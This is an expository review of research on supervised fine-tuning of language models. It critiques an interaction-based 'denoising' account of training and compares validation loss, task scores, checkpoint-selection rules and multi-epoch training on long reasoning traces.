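Zhang and colleagues summarize their results as five findings, which they report for all seven runs except where they had no comparison model.

1. Few new interactions emerge in the first stage. The vast majority emerge in the second.
2. The few early ones tend to be simpler, more often shared with the comparison model and less prone to cancel. The many later ones are mostly of high order, and they largely cancel.
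3. Nearly all removal happens in the first stage.
4. The removed interactions are mostly of high order. Almost none appear in the comparison model, so $\gamma$ is close to zero, and their effects almost completely cancel, so $\rho$ is close to zero as well.
5. A small set of interactions survives throughout. These are mostly of low order, cancel less than the others, and in most cases have a $\gamma$ above 50%.

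The figure of about 1,000 steps comes from the preserved set, whose composition hardly changed after that point. Zhang and colleagues offer it as an example of how short the denoising stage is. They recommend interactions as a guide to early stopping, which means ending training before a model overfits, but they give no numerical rule for where the denoising stage ends. A developer following this advice would have to judge the boundary from a graph.

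After the set of preserved interactions has settled, those interactions continue to grow stronger. Zhang and colleagues count the strengthening of good existing interactions among the benefits of SFT, so by their own account one benefit continues into the stage they call overfitting. This is in some tension with the claim that the useful part of SFT is over by then.

The effects could also be growing stronger only because the model is becoming more confident. If the probability of the correct emotion label rises from 0.9 to 0.999, the log-odds rise from 2.2 to 6.9, so the effects that add up to the score have to grow too, even though the model's answer stays the same. In that case, the strengthening would not change accuracy.

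### Predicting the answer from preserved interactions

Zhang and colleagues then asked whether the preserved interactions are the "backbone" of the model's predictions. They took prompts from the test set and added up the effects of one category of interactions at a time. They converted each total back into a probability for the first token of the correct response, and calculated the loss. If the effects in a category add up to $\Sigma$, the probability and the loss are

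$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\Sigma}}, \qquad \text{loss} = \ln(1 + e^{-\Sigma}).$$

The loss was lower with only the preserved interactions than with only the removed ones, and lower with only the early interactions than with only the late ones. The preserved and early interactions also contributed more on average. Zhang and colleagues present these results and the values of $\rho$ as three consistent pieces of evidence.

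However, all three results depend on the same total, $\Sigma$. The average contribution is $\Sigma$ divided by the number of interactions, and $\rho$ is the size of $\Sigma$ divided by the sum of the absolute effects. When the effects in a category cancel, $\Sigma$ is near zero, so the average contribution and $\rho$ are also near zero, and the loss is about $\ln 2$, or 0.69, the same as for a coin flip. A category with a total of 3 would have a loss of 0.05. The prediction test therefore confirms that the preserved effects push in the right direction on new prompts, but it is not a separate reason to regard the removed ones as noise.

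It also doesn't show that a model with only the preserved interactions would work. To find the interactions for a new prompt, the researchers have to run the complete model on every masked version of that prompt, then divide up a score that the model produced. The comparison they describe is between the categories and doesn't include the loss for the full set of interactions. Without that baseline, we can't tell how much worse the predictions are when only the preserved interactions are used, so we can't call those interactions sufficient.

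### How the definitions shape the results

Part of the contrast between good preserved interactions and bad removed ones comes from how the study sorts them. An interaction counts as preserved only if it exceeds the threshold at every checkpoint. If an interaction near the threshold has an independent 80% chance of exceeding it at each of ten checkpoints, its chance of being preserved is $0.8^{10}$, or about 11%. A strong, stable interaction easily meets the requirement. Since errors in the scores disturb high-order effects most, the preserved interactions would tend to be strong and simple even if fine-tuning were no more likely to keep such interactions than others.

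The same weak interactions can inflate the newly emerged category, because each one counts as new whenever it rises back above the threshold. Ren and colleagues had already acknowledged that networks might regain removed interactions in the second phase, but they didn't consider this a problem because the initial interactions in their networks were meaningless. In a pretrained model, however, a returning interaction might be a pattern learned from trillions of tokens of text. Zhang and colleagues don't report how many of the "new" interactions are old ones.

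The cancellation measure, for its part, depends on the size of the set. If $m$ effects have equal size and random signs, the expected value of $\rho$ is about

$$\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi m}} \approx \frac{0.8}{\sqrt{m}}.$$

That is 25% for ten interactions and 8% for a hundred. The few interactions that emerge early would therefore have a higher $\rho$ than the many that emerge late, even if both groups were pure noise. Size alone is unlikely to explain very high values of $\rho$, but the formula predicts some of the fall in $\rho$ as the newly emerged set grows. The graphs also make the decline look larger, because no interactions have emerged before the first step and Zhang and colleagues start the curve for newly emerged interactions at 100% by convention. They start the curve for removed interactions at zero, and state that neither starting point enters their quantitative comparisons.

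A more serious problem is that the comparison models had also been fine-tuned on the same dataset, whereas the removed interactions come from the model before fine-tuning. If Qwen and Llama both had a pattern at the start and SFT removed it from both, the pattern would count as peculiar to Qwen because the fine-tuned Llama model no longer has it. If SFT tends to remove the same patterns from different models, $\gamma$ will be close to zero for removed interactions whether or not they were noise. A comparison with the other model before its fine-tuning would settle this, but Zhang and colleagues don't report one.

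For the interactions that emerge late, the same choice works against the study's conclusion, which makes that conclusion a little more credible. Two models that memorize accidental patterns in the same dataset could end up sharing them, which would make $\gamma$ too high, yet Zhang and colleagues found little sharing. A 2025 study by He and colleagues used a better comparison for this purpose. Its second network learned from the test examples, so a shared interaction had to hold in data that the first network had never seen. The fine-tuning study also compares Llama-3 with a close relative, Llama-2, so the concern about the two Qwen models applies there too.

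Simple interactions are also more likely to be shared by chance. Suppose the comparison model has salient effects for eight of ten single words and for five of the 252 sets of five words. If signs agree half the time, a random single-word effect has a 40% chance of counting as generalizable, and a random five-word effect has a 1% chance. A $\gamma$ above 50% for mostly low-order interactions is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the rate expected by chance.

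### Loss and task performance

In their introduction, Zhang and colleagues write that the emergence of overfitted patterns is "strongly correlated" with a growing gap between training and test loss. They don't return to this claim in their results or report a correlation coefficient, and none of their figure captions mentions a curve of training and test loss. The claim may well still be true of the fine-tuned models, since the studies of small networks did include such curves. But even a strong correlation wouldn't show whether the test loss itself rose.

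The study also reports no task performance, whether accuracy on emotion labels, scores on legal questions or assessments of responses to general instructions. It therefore doesn't show whether the model classifies emotions better at step 1,000 or after 30 epochs. This is the most important gap in the evidence, because the advice to stop early depends on the answer. Filling it would take little work, at least for GoEmotions, where a program can check the labels.

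The early checkpoint would not necessarily perform better. *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* reports that when models were trained on long reasoning traces, their performance in other domains first fell and then recovered with further training, so an early checkpoint made SFT look worse than it was.

### A fall and then a rise

Despite these problems, one result is hard to explain away. The preserved and newly emerged sets together make up all the salient interactions at a given time:

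$$|\Omega_t| = |P_t| + |E_t|.$$

Zhang and colleagues find few interactions in either set at the end of the first stage. The total number of interactions must therefore have fallen well below its starting level, and it rises again when the later interactions emerge. This pattern doesn't depend on which interactions count as preserved or on what the comparison model contains.

Unstable extraction alone can't produce this sequence. At the first checkpoint, it would make some interactions seem to disappear and about as many others seem to emerge, so the total would stay roughly level.

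The unstated threshold is a more plausible source of error. If it is tied to the largest effect, an early jump in a few strong effects could produce the fall by raising the threshold above interactions that hadn't changed. If it is fixed, the models' growing confidence could produce the late rise. Neither rule would easily produce both, so there is probably a real change in how the models respond to masked prompts. The change appears in several model families and on three kinds of data, though always with LoRA and much the same settings. So far, no other group seems to have replicated the result, and no review seems to have been published.

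The term "denoising" suggests that the model had faulty patterns and lost them, but it may only have learned how to begin its answer. Before fine-tuning, an assistant asked to name an emotion might start with a phrase such as "The comment expresses" and give the bare label a probability of 0.001. The score measures only the log-odds of the first token of the reference response, which here is the label. If masking a word raises the probability from 0.001 to 0.002, the score rises by 0.69, as much as for a rise from 0.50 to 0.67. Minor irregularities in the probability of an unlikely token would therefore register as large interactions, many of them of high order. Once the model had learned to answer with a bare label, those irregularities would matter much less and the interactions would disappear.

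If this explanation is right, the early stage would still be brief and useful, since a model that answers in the required format is easier to use. But the lost interactions would have come from measuring an answer the model wasn't going to give, not from errors in its judgement of emotions. Researchers could test this by showing the original model a few correctly formatted answers in the prompt before measuring it. If most of the high-order interactions vanished without any training, learning the answer format would account for most of the denoising stage.

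## What counts as overfitting when loss and performance disagree

Zhang and colleagues call everything after the denoising stage "overfitting" because noise-like interactions multiply there. Most people who work on SFT use the word for something else, and they don't all mean the same thing by it. It has at least four meanings:

1. Validation loss rises.
2. Task performance falls on new prompts of the kind the model trained on.
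3. Abilities outside the trained task decline. For example, a model that has learned to answer support requests may get worse at following other instructions.
4. Noise-like interactions multiply.

A rising loss or a growing number of interactions matters only if the model also gives worse answers or loses abilities. In several experiments, the loss rose while the answers improved.

### Rising loss, better answers

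Validation loss depends on how confident a model is, as well as on whether it prefers the right token. Suppose that early in training a model gives the reference token a probability of 0.7 in 80 out of 100 places. In the other 20, it prefers a different token and gives the reference token only 0.2. The average loss is

$$0.80 \times 0.36 + 0.20 \times 1.61 \approx 0.61.$$

After more training, the model gives the reference token a probability of 0.97 in 84 places and 0.01 in the other 16. The average loss is now

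$$0.84 \times 0.03 + 0.16 \times 4.61 \approx 0.76.$$

The loss has risen by a quarter, even though the model now ranks the reference token first in 84 places instead of 80. The entire increase comes from the 16 places where the model assigns high probability to a different token.

In *Training Language Models to Follow Instructions with Human Feedback* (2022), OpenAI's paper on InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues report that the validation loss of their SFT models began to rise after one epoch. They trained for 16 epochs anyway, because longer training improved both people's ratings of the answers and the scores from a reward model, which predicts such ratings. They used the reward model's scores to choose the final SFT model.

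Ye, Blanchet, Bayati and colleagues (2026), in *A Few Teacher Steps Go a Long Way*, found the same pattern in agents, models that carry out a task over several turns. In one experiment, a 3-billion-parameter model learned from a much larger model's demonstrations on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from more than one Wikipedia article. The smaller model could search Wikipedia up to four times before answering. After each epoch, the researchers tested it on 3,000 other questions. They also measured validation loss on demonstrations for 818 further questions.

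The loss reached its lowest point after about one epoch and then rose with every further epoch. In 10 of the 11 runs with a recorded loss curve, the checkpoint from the end of the first epoch had the lowest loss of those saved. The most accurate checkpoint always came from the third epoch or later. These are the percentages of correct answers in the seven-epoch runs, all of which used the same 1,000 training questions:

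| Demonstrations per question | Epoch 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45.4 | 49.3 | 51.7 | 51.1 | 51.7 | 52.1 | 51.8 |
| 2 | 48.0 | 50.3 | 51.0 | 51.8 | 51.7 | 51.5 | 50.9 |
| 3 | 48.6 | 50.5 | 52.0 | 51.3 | 52.0 | 52.3 | 52.6 |
| 4 | 50.0 | 50.7 | 52.1 | 53.2 | 53.2 | 52.7 | 53.9 |

Each figure has a margin of error of about 1.8 points. According to Ye and colleagues, choosing the checkpoint with the lowest loss would have reduced accuracy by 2.1 to 6.7 points, with a median of 3.9. These reductions are probably slightly overstated, since the best of several noisy scores is partly luck. But even the last checkpoint beat the first by 2.9 to 6.4 points in the four runs shown.

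Accuracy mostly levelled off after three or four epochs, and further training did no obvious harm. With one demonstration per question, an epoch was only 46 steps and the whole run was 322, so the loss began to rise after about 46 steps, while accuracy kept improving for at least another 90.

### What extra epochs can cost

A rising loss can still coincide with damage that a test on the trained task wouldn't reveal. O'Neill, Jayasekara and Partridge (2026), in *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning*, looked for such damage by measuring validation loss alongside quality on the trained task and the ability to follow other instructions. They work at the AI company Baseten and used datasets from four of its customers' tasks, labelled security, leasing, support and docs.

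For each task, the researchers trained models on 5,000 examples for one, two, four or eight epochs. Each length was a separate run in which the learning rate rose and then fully decayed. They used the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 and Llama 3.1 models, with both LoRA and full fine-tuning, and also a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. Automated judges graded answers on the trained task using criteria the customers had approved. The researchers measured general instruction-following with IFEval, a test whose instructions, such as a word limit, can be checked by a program.

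Validation loss was lowest after about two epochs. It then rose steadily up to the eighth in every combination of model, method and task, by 40% to 120% on the harder tasks. O'Neill and colleagues report no matching fall in task performance. In their detailed results, they write that the grades held steady or rose through eight epochs, but in their conclusion they write that the grades did not improve.

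Instruction-following, as measured by IFEval, did get worse with more epochs in about half the combinations. Scores fell most steeply on tasks with many instructions and stayed flat on tasks that mainly involved extracting information. Qwen3-8B scored 0.78 before tuning, 0.73 after two epochs of full fine-tuning on the support data, and 0.34 after eight. Scores fell by similar amounts with LoRA and full fine-tuning.

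O'Neill and colleagues add that most of this loss comes from doing any fine-tuning, and that extra epochs only make it worse. The support example doesn't fit, because the model lost 0.05 in the first two epochs and 0.39 in the next six. Other combinations presumably lost more at the start. If most of the damage usually happens within two epochs, early stopping can prevent only the smaller part.

The researchers also tested each model on the three tasks it hadn't trained on. After the longest training, average scores on the trained task were 0.32 to 0.66 higher than the untuned model's for docs, support and security, and slightly higher for leasing. Average scores on the other tasks had all fallen, by 0.05 to 0.44. Testing only the trained task would have shown an improvement and no sign of overfitting.

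This damage may not show up in validation loss either. O'Neill and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on the support data for eight epochs with a constant learning rate, and compared it with a run in which the rate declined as usual. The constant-rate run had a slightly lower validation loss (0.13 versus 0.14) but had lost much more of its general ability, with an IFEval score of 0.15 versus 0.39. This is a single comparison, but it suggests that some of the damage comes from keeping the learning rate high for a long time, and not only from repeating examples.

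The steady grades on the trained task may not carry over to ordinary datasets. The researchers had a model revise each training response until it passed the task's own evaluation, so a model that imitates this data very closely does almost exactly what the judge rewards. Ordinary datasets contain mistakes, so training on them for eight epochs might do more harm to performance on the trained task itself.

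### More examples, the same number of epochs

O'Neill and colleagues next tested whether a larger dataset would allow more epochs. They used LoRA to train the two 8-billion-parameter models on 10,000 or 15,000 examples from three of the tasks, for one, two or four epochs. The larger datasets lowered the loss but barely changed the best number of epochs. In all 12 combinations of model, task and dataset size, validation loss was lowest with one or two epochs. IFEval scores were lower after four epochs than after one in 10 of the 12, by 0.15 on average. Scores on the trained task sometimes peaked at four epochs, but each score was measured on only 50 examples.

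These results fit a limit on repetition better than a limit on training time. With a batch size of 16, two epochs take 625 steps on 5,000 examples and 1,875 on 15,000, so the loss turned later on the larger dataset, roughly in proportion to the number of distinct examples. If the useful stage lasted a fixed number of steps, the best number of epochs should have fallen as the dataset grew. The researchers didn't try three epochs, so the turning point could lie anywhere between one and four.

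Validation loss can still help compare one-epoch runs. O'Neill and colleagues also compared 220 such runs with different learning rates and batch sizes. For a given model, dataset and fine-tuning method, runs with lower loss generally got better grades. The rank correlations ranged from −0.38 to −0.88, where −1 would mean that the run with the lower loss always got the better grade. A lower loss within a single epoch probably means that the model has learned the task better, whereas a higher loss after several epochs may mostly reflect overconfidence, which doesn't affect the grade.

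Comparisons between model families are less reliable. Before any fine-tuning, Llama models predicted the reference responses on some tasks better than Qwen models of similar size did, but wrote answers that got lower grades.

### Choosing a checkpoint

Developers usually save several checkpoints during training and keep one. Chang, Zhang and Wu (2026), in *From Checkpoint Variation to Selection Gains in Supervised Fine-Tuning*, studied how much developers gain by choosing carefully. Their main collection has 75 completed runs, mostly on small sets of mathematics problems, with models of 1.7 to 14 billion parameters. The runs lasted 249 to 756 steps, with a checkpoint every 25 steps. In a typical run, the best checkpoint scored 3.5 points higher than the worst, so the choice seems to matter.

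They compared three rules for choosing a checkpoint with the simple policy of keeping the last one:

- Keep the checkpoint with the lowest validation loss.
- Let every checkpoint answer a set of validation questions, and keep the one with the most correct answers.
- Find the most common answer among all the checkpoints for each question, and keep the checkpoint that gives it most often. This rule, called checkpoint agreement, doesn't require knowing the correct answers.

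The researchers then tested the chosen checkpoints on different questions. Across the 75 runs, the checkpoint with the lowest validation loss was on average 0.76 points less accurate than the final checkpoint (95% confidence interval 0.22 to 1.32).

A more detailed analysis covered 60 of the mathematics runs, with about 310 validation examples for each. The team also fixed an analysis plan, then trained 12 new models on commonsense questions and used 1,024 validation questions to choose among their checkpoints. They also returned to 12 existing runs on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, with a larger pool of 1,024 validation questions. The table shows the difference in accuracy from the last checkpoint, in percentage points, with 95% intervals in brackets.

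| Rule | Mathematics | Commonsense | GSM8K, larger pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest validation loss | −0.70 (−1.37 to −0.09) | −0.96 (−1.38 to −0.26) | −0.10 (−0.97 to 1.36) |
| Most correct answers | 0.01 (−0.33 to 0.35) | 0.09 (−0.06 to 0.22) | 0.35 (−0.36 to 1.34) |
| Checkpoint agreement | 0.15 (−0.08 to 0.37) | 0.12 (−0.03 to 0.28) | 0.03 (−0.28 to 0.39) |

In the mathematics and commonsense experiments, the two rules that use the models' answers beat validation loss by 0.7 to 1.1 points, but neither clearly beat the last checkpoint. Chang and colleagues describe the gain over the last checkpoint as unresolved, because the intervals include both small losses and small gains. The intervals for mathematics and commonsense do make an average gain of more than about 0.4 points unlikely. The GSM8K intervals are much wider, and too wide to show even whether validation loss is a bad rule there.

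Increasing the number of validation examples from 32 to about 310 in the mathematics experiment raised the accuracy of the chosen checkpoints by 0.32 points for the rule based on correct answers and 0.29 points for the rule based on agreement. These gains mostly brought the two rules up to the level of the last checkpoint.

The best and worst checkpoints differ by 3.5 points, yet careful selection gains almost nothing, partly because the checkpoint that scores highest often does so by chance. Chang and colleagues split the test questions in half, picked the most accurate checkpoint on one half and scored it on both. It beat the last checkpoint by 1.33 points on the half used to pick it and by 0.05 points on the other half.

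A rough calculation shows why small differences are so hard to find. Suppose that for 10% of questions, exactly one of two checkpoints gives the right answer. With $n$ validation questions, the standard error of the difference in their accuracy is about

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.10}{n}},$$

which is 1.8 points when $n$ is 305. To detect a true difference of half a point, the standard error should be no more than about a quarter of a point, which would take 16,000 questions.

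The HotpotQA results are consistent with this. In all 12 runs on full demonstrations that Ye and colleagues list, the last checkpoint was within 1.2 points of the best.

### A peak in the middle of training

In another case, a checkpoint from the middle of training solved the most tasks. Sandha, Bansal and Sundararajan (2026), in *Fix How It Acts, Not How It Thinks*, fine-tuned a 120-billion-parameter Nemotron model to work on programming tasks from a command line. They trained it to imitate a stronger model's actions, with a penalty that kept its reasoning close to the original. They tested four checkpoints on 67 tasks from a benchmark called Terminal-Bench 2.1:

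| Step | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| 75 | 46 |
| 100 | 52.5 (average of four runs) |
| 125 | 51 |
| 158 | 49 |

Training was a single pass over 3,767 sequences, so repeated epochs can't explain the decline after step 100. Tasks did repeat, though, because the sequences came from only 489 of them. Sandha and colleagues think the later checkpoints had moved too far from the original model.

Chance could also explain the decline. For a model that solves about three quarters of 67 tasks, the standard deviation between runs could be up to 3.5 tasks. That is as large as the difference between step 100 and step 158, and three of the four checkpoints had only one run. The rise from 46 to 52.5 is somewhat better evidence that training hadn't gone far enough by step 75.

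Sandha and colleagues chose step 100 by its score on 67 of the benchmark's 89 tasks, then reported 69.1% on all 89, compared with NVIDIA's figure of 60.7% for the original model. Some of that gain may come from choosing the checkpoint this way, which risks the kind of luck that Chang and colleagues measured. For a second model, stored at lower precision, Sandha and colleagues chose the checkpoint before any testing, by how far its weights had moved. That model gained only 1.2 points over its original on the same benchmark. They attribute the smaller gain to the limits that low precision puts on small updates, which is plausible, but the two gains are hard to compare because they chose the checkpoints differently.

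The best checkpoint also depends on any training that follows SFT. In *SignalReasoner*, Sun (2026) fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter model on worked solutions to mathematical problems, many of them in wireless communications, and then continued with reinforcement learning. During SFT, the validation loss fell from 1.01 to 0.684 and then gradually rose to about 0.71. Reinforcement learning worked noticeably worse when it started from the last SFT checkpoint than from an earlier one, though Sun gives no figures for the difference.

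His explanation is that the last checkpoint had fit the style of the training examples too closely. Reinforcement learning improves a model by rewarding the better of its own attempts, so it is less effective when the attempts are all alike. A model could therefore score well on the trained task and still be a poor starting point for reinforcement learning.

### When to stop training

Early stopping makes most sense as a way to protect abilities outside the trained task. O'Neill and colleagues conclude that the loss of general ability, rather than validation loss or quality on the task, should limit the number of epochs. Developers have to test those abilities directly, because validation loss on the trained task doesn't measure them. Chang and colleagues tested models only on the kinds of problem the models were trained on, so their results for the last checkpoint don't account for any loss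 of other abilities.

If only the trained task matters, stopping as soon as validation loss rises is usually a mistake. That rule would have ended InstructGPT's training after one of its 16 epochs. Keeping the last checkpoint is a sensible default for runs of a few hundred steps like those of Chang and colleagues, but they didn't study anything close to the 30 epochs that Zhang and colleagues used. Where the last checkpoint falls depends on how much training the developer planned, which can be far too much.

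Stopping a long run early also differs from planning a short one, because the learning rate declines before the end of a planned short run but may still be high when the developer interrupts a long one. The IFEval scores of 0.15 and 0.39 suggest that lowering the learning rate can preserve general ability. The difference mattered less on the trained task, HotpotQA, where a completed three-epoch run and a seven-epoch run stopped after its third epoch differed by at most two points, in no consistent direction.

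This distinction affects the advice to stop after the denoising stage. If Zhang and colleagues trained on all the GoEmotions comments, the learning rate was still rising at step 1,000. A model stopped there would not have gone through the declining part of the schedule, so it might differ considerably from one trained on a schedule planned for 1,000 steps.

Their proposal to use interactions to decide when to stop training has another problem. Nobody seems to have shown that growth in noise-like interactions predicts worse answers or lost abilities in fine-tuned language models. In the group's earlier studies of small networks, test accuracy kept rising while more complex interactions appeared.

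Validation loss could also rise while the measured interactions stay the same, because the interactions concern only the first token of a response and the loss also depends on later tokens. The number of salient interactions and the loss could also rise together without the answers getting worse, because growing confidence can increase the number of salient interactions and raises the loss wherever the model disagrees with the reference. In that case, a developer could learn little about answer quality from a correlation between them.

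Interactions are also slow to calculate. At 40 seconds per input, 305 validation prompts would take about 3.4 hours for each checkpoint. For a task like emotion labelling, it's much faster to have the model answer the prompts and count the correct labels. Calculating interactions still requires reference answers, unlike measuring checkpoint agreement.

Interactions could still be worth the computation if they gave early warning of damage that ordinary tests miss. Researchers could check this by choosing checkpoints by their interactions on one set of prompts and testing them on another, as Chang and colleagues did with their rules. They could also test abilities outside the trained task. The chosen checkpoints would have to outperform both the last checkpoint of the same run and a shorter run with a complete learning-rate schedule.

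## Why longer training helps on long reasoning traces

A long reasoning trace is a training response that contains the steps for solving a problem, often thousands of tokens of them, followed by an answer. Developers usually collect these traces by having a stronger model solve problems and saving its work. Two studies from early 2026 found large gains from training models on such traces for many epochs, although the two-stage account would predict mostly harm.

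### Repeating a small dataset

Kopiczko and colleagues asked whether it is better to train on many examples once or on fewer examples many times. They trained three base models on traces from the open data made for Olmo 3, which cover mathematics, programming, precise instructions and conversation. After removing traces longer than 10,000 tokens, they drew training sets that doubled in size from 200 to 51,200 examples, with each set containing all the smaller ones.

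Every run used a batch size of one, had its own complete learning-rate schedule and took at most 51,200 steps. The researchers tested the models on AIME problems from 2024 and 2025 and on GPQA, which consists of four-option, graduate-level science questions. The table shows the average percentage accuracy on these three tests for runs of 51,200 steps. The last column shows the percentage of tokens in a sample of training responses for which Olmo3-7B's top prediction was correct.

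| Epochs | Distinct examples | Olmo3-7B | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-4B | Training tokens predicted (Olmo3-7B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51,200 | 17.2 | 15.0 | 8.4 | 75.7 |
| 2 | 25,600 | 22.6 | 18.9 | 16.2 | 78.8 |
| 4 | 12,800 | 27.6 | 25.4 | 21.8 | 84.1 |
| 8 | 6,400 | 36.5 | 33.4 | 29.1 | 92.2 |
| 16 | 3,200 | 38.5 | 37.6 | 25.7 | 98.0 |
| 32 | 1,600 | 38.8 | 36.2 | 22.9 | 100.0 |
| 64 | 800 | 38.9 | 34.4 | 18.7 | 100.0 |
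| 128 | 400 | 38.4 | 30.4 | 12.4 | 100.0 |

Olmo3-7B reached about 39% after 32 epochs on 1,600 examples, compared with 17% after one epoch on 51,200. It did almost as well with 400 examples. The gains levelled off once the model had memorized nearly all of its training responses, while validation loss kept rising.

These runs don't show that extra examples are worthless, because the runs with more examples also had fewer repetitions. A second experiment helps separate the two effects. The researchers trained Olmo3-7B on solutions to mathematics problems written by a finished Qwen3-8B reasoning model. One pass through 6,400 solutions gave an average accuracy of 10.6%. Four passes through the same solutions raised it to 24.1%, while one pass through 25,600 solutions, which takes equally long, raised it only to 13.3%.

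But at 16 epochs, going from 400 to 1,600 solutions raised accuracy from 26.1% to 35.5%. Some of that gain may come from taking four times as many training steps. When the solutions came from a much weaker model, Qwen3-0.6B, the same increase in data made almost no difference (20.6% and 20.8%). So more examples helped when they were good and the model saw them often enough.

### Finishing the answer

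Olmo3-7B finished only 24% of its answers within the 30,000-token limit after one epoch, and about 89% after 32 epochs. A model that reaches the limit never states an answer, so it gets no credit for its reasoning. The limit was three times the length of the longest training trace, so the model ran out of tokens because it hadn't learned when to stop, not because it was faithfully imitating long examples.

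For GPQA, the researchers counted how many of Olmo3-7B's 792 answers were finished and how many were correct:

| Epochs | Distinct examples | Finished | Correct among finished | Correct overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51,200 | 30.8% | 43.0% | 13.3% |
| 4 | 12,800 | 61.6% | 45.7% | 28.2% |
| 16 | 3,200 | 98.6% | 40.6% | 40.0% |

The overall figure is the product of the two before it. It is a few points higher here than in the main GPQA results for the same settings, where it is 11.5%, 20.2% and 34.0%. Between one and 16 epochs, the share of finished answers tripled, while accuracy among finished answers changed little. If the one-epoch model had finished 98.6% of its answers with the same 43% accuracy, it would have scored 42%, slightly more than the 16-epoch model.

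That calculation probably overestimates the one-epoch model, because the questions it finished were presumably easier. The 16-epoch model finished 537 more answers and got 212 more right, or 39% of the additional answers, while guessing among four options would give 25%. So the extra answers contain real reasoning, but we can't tell whether the one-epoch model could have done the same reasoning. Researchers could find out by cutting off its reasoning at the limit and asking for an answer.

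There is no such breakdown for AIME, where guessing is almost useless. After one epoch on 51,200 examples, Olmo3-7B solved 47% of the AIME 2024 problems at least once in 16 attempts, compared with 80% after 16 epochs on 3,200 examples. The improvement could mean that the model reasoned better, or only that more of its attempts reached an answer.

### What repetition might teach

Kopiczko and colleagues suggest that repetition draws out abilities the base model already has rather than teaching new ones. As evidence, they sorted the Qwen3-8B solutions by whether the final answer was correct, then trained Olmo3-7B for 16 epochs on 400 examples that were either all correct or all wrong. The model trained on wrong solutions scored 40.0% on AIME 2024, 33.3% on AIME 2025 and 29.3% on GPQA, compared with 37.3%, 34.2% and 23.4% for the one trained on correct solutions.

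If the model were mainly learning mathematics from the traces, training on the wrong ones should have produced worse results. The researchers point out that wrong solutions tend to come from harder problems, which may make them more useful. Either way, the model seems to have learned a way of working through problems, including the habit of reaching a conclusion, and a few hundred examples may be enough to teach it.

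This still doesn't explain why 400 repeated traces teach the habit better than 51,200 different ones, each of which also ends properly. The researchers leave the question open. One possibility, which they don't test, is that long answers give the model more chances to make a mistake. If each token had a 1 in 10,000 chance of sending the reasoning into a dead end, an answer of 10,000 tokens would have a 63% chance of reaching at least one. At 1 in 100,000, the chance would be about 10%. The researchers did find that repetition makes the model more certain of each next token. That certainty raises validation loss, but it might also make dead ends less likely.

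The learning rate can't easily explain the advantage of repetition. The researchers chose each model's rate by trying several values on the one-epoch run with 51,200 examples, then used that rate for every other run. This favours the one-epoch run, because tuning the rate separately for the repeated runs could only have raised their scores.

The learning rate might explain some of the declines at the bottom of the table, since a rate that suits one epoch may be too high for 128. Qwen3-4B did best with eight epochs and fell from 29% to 12% by 128, while Qwen3-8B peaked at 16. Qwen3-4B also had a higher learning rate than the other two models, so its early peak may not be due to size alone. And because the number of examples shrinks as the number of epochs grows, the decline could come from too much repetition or too little variety. Even so, Qwen3-4B did better with 128 epochs on 400 examples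 than with one epoch on 51,200.

The researchers recommend stopping when the model predicts nearly all its training tokens correctly. This works well for Olmo3-7B but less well for Qwen3-4B, which had already fallen 3.4 points below its peak when it predicted 99.9% of the tokens correctly. Each setting was run only once, so small differences like this are uncertain.

They also checked for forgetting with MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. Repeating 200 examples caused less forgetting than a single pass through larger datasets for the same number of training steps. But the test compares the probabilities the model gives to the answer options and doesn't require it to write anything, so it would miss the loss of instruction-following that O'Neill and colleagues found after extra epochs.

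### Worse before better

In April 2026, *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* followed models through training and tested them on subjects absent from the training data. The main dataset had 20,480 mathematics problems with reasoning traces from Qwen3-32B. Each trace ended in a correct answer and was at most 16,384 tokens long. The default run lasted eight epochs of 80 steps each, with 256 examples per step.

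The table shows average scores for Qwen3-14B-Base over three runs with different random seeds. LiveCodeBench consists of programming problems, and IFEval is the instruction-following test that O'Neill and colleagues used. The last column is the average length of the model's GPQA answers.

| Step | AIME 2024 | LiveCodeBench | GPQA | IFEval | Tokens per GPQA answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 14.7 | 37.5 | 41.8 | 64.2 | 1,000 |
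| 20 | 24.3 | 15.5 | 29.3 | 35.6 | 23,300 |
| 40 | 39.1 | 38.6 | 40.3 | 45.4 | 19,200 |
| 80 | 48.3 | 42.0 | 46.1 | 58.2 | 17,000 |
| 160 | 55.3 | 48.2 | 51.7 | 61.7 | 14,100 |
| 320 | 61.3 | 53.3 | 60.0 | 65.9 | 10,000 |
| 640 | 66.0 | 54.5 | 63.4 | 68.4 | 9,000 |

By step 20, a quarter of the way through the first epoch, the model had lost more than half its programming score and nearly half its instruction-following score. It then recovered and exceeded its starting scores on all four tests. A developer who stopped after one epoch would have concluded that training on mathematics damages instruction-following, but that damage was gone after four epochs.

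The fall coincides with much longer answers. At step 20, the average GPQA answer was longer than any training trace, and many answers must have hit the limit of 32,768 tokens. As with Olmo3-7B, the model had learned to keep reasoning before it learned to conclude. On one geometry problem, the model from step 40 repeatedly wrote that it was stuck and ran out of tokens. The model from step 640 made an arithmetic error on the same problem, found it by checking with a second method, and answered correctly.

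The programming score was back at its original level by step 40, and the first epoch lasted until step 80, so repetition can't explain that part of the recovery. It could explain the gains after step 80, when the model had already seen every example.

The pattern also appeared with traces from a different teacher, with programming data instead of mathematics, and in other model families, but the recovery wasn't always complete. Granite-4.1-8B, which the researchers describe as a clear case of dip and recovery, gained 18 points on AIME and 36 on LiveCodeBench over the eight epochs, but its IFEval score fell from 55.2 to 26.5 and recovered only to 42.3 by the end.

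### Passes matter more than steps

The researchers also compared three ways of using 640 training steps on Qwen3-14B-Base. The table also includes their single-epoch run, which took 80 steps.

| Distinct examples | Epochs | Batch size | Steps | AIME 2024 | LiveCodeBench | GPQA | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20,480 | 8 | 256 | 640 | 66.0 | 55.1 | 63.3 | 68.9 |
| about 2,500 | 8 | 32 | 640 | 61.7 | 51.7 | 59.9 | 63.4 |
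| 20,480 | 1 | 32 | 640 | 48.0 | 45.4 | 46.8 | 59.8 |
| 20,480 | 1 | 256 | 80 | 44.3 | 42.2 | 44.6 | 54.3 |

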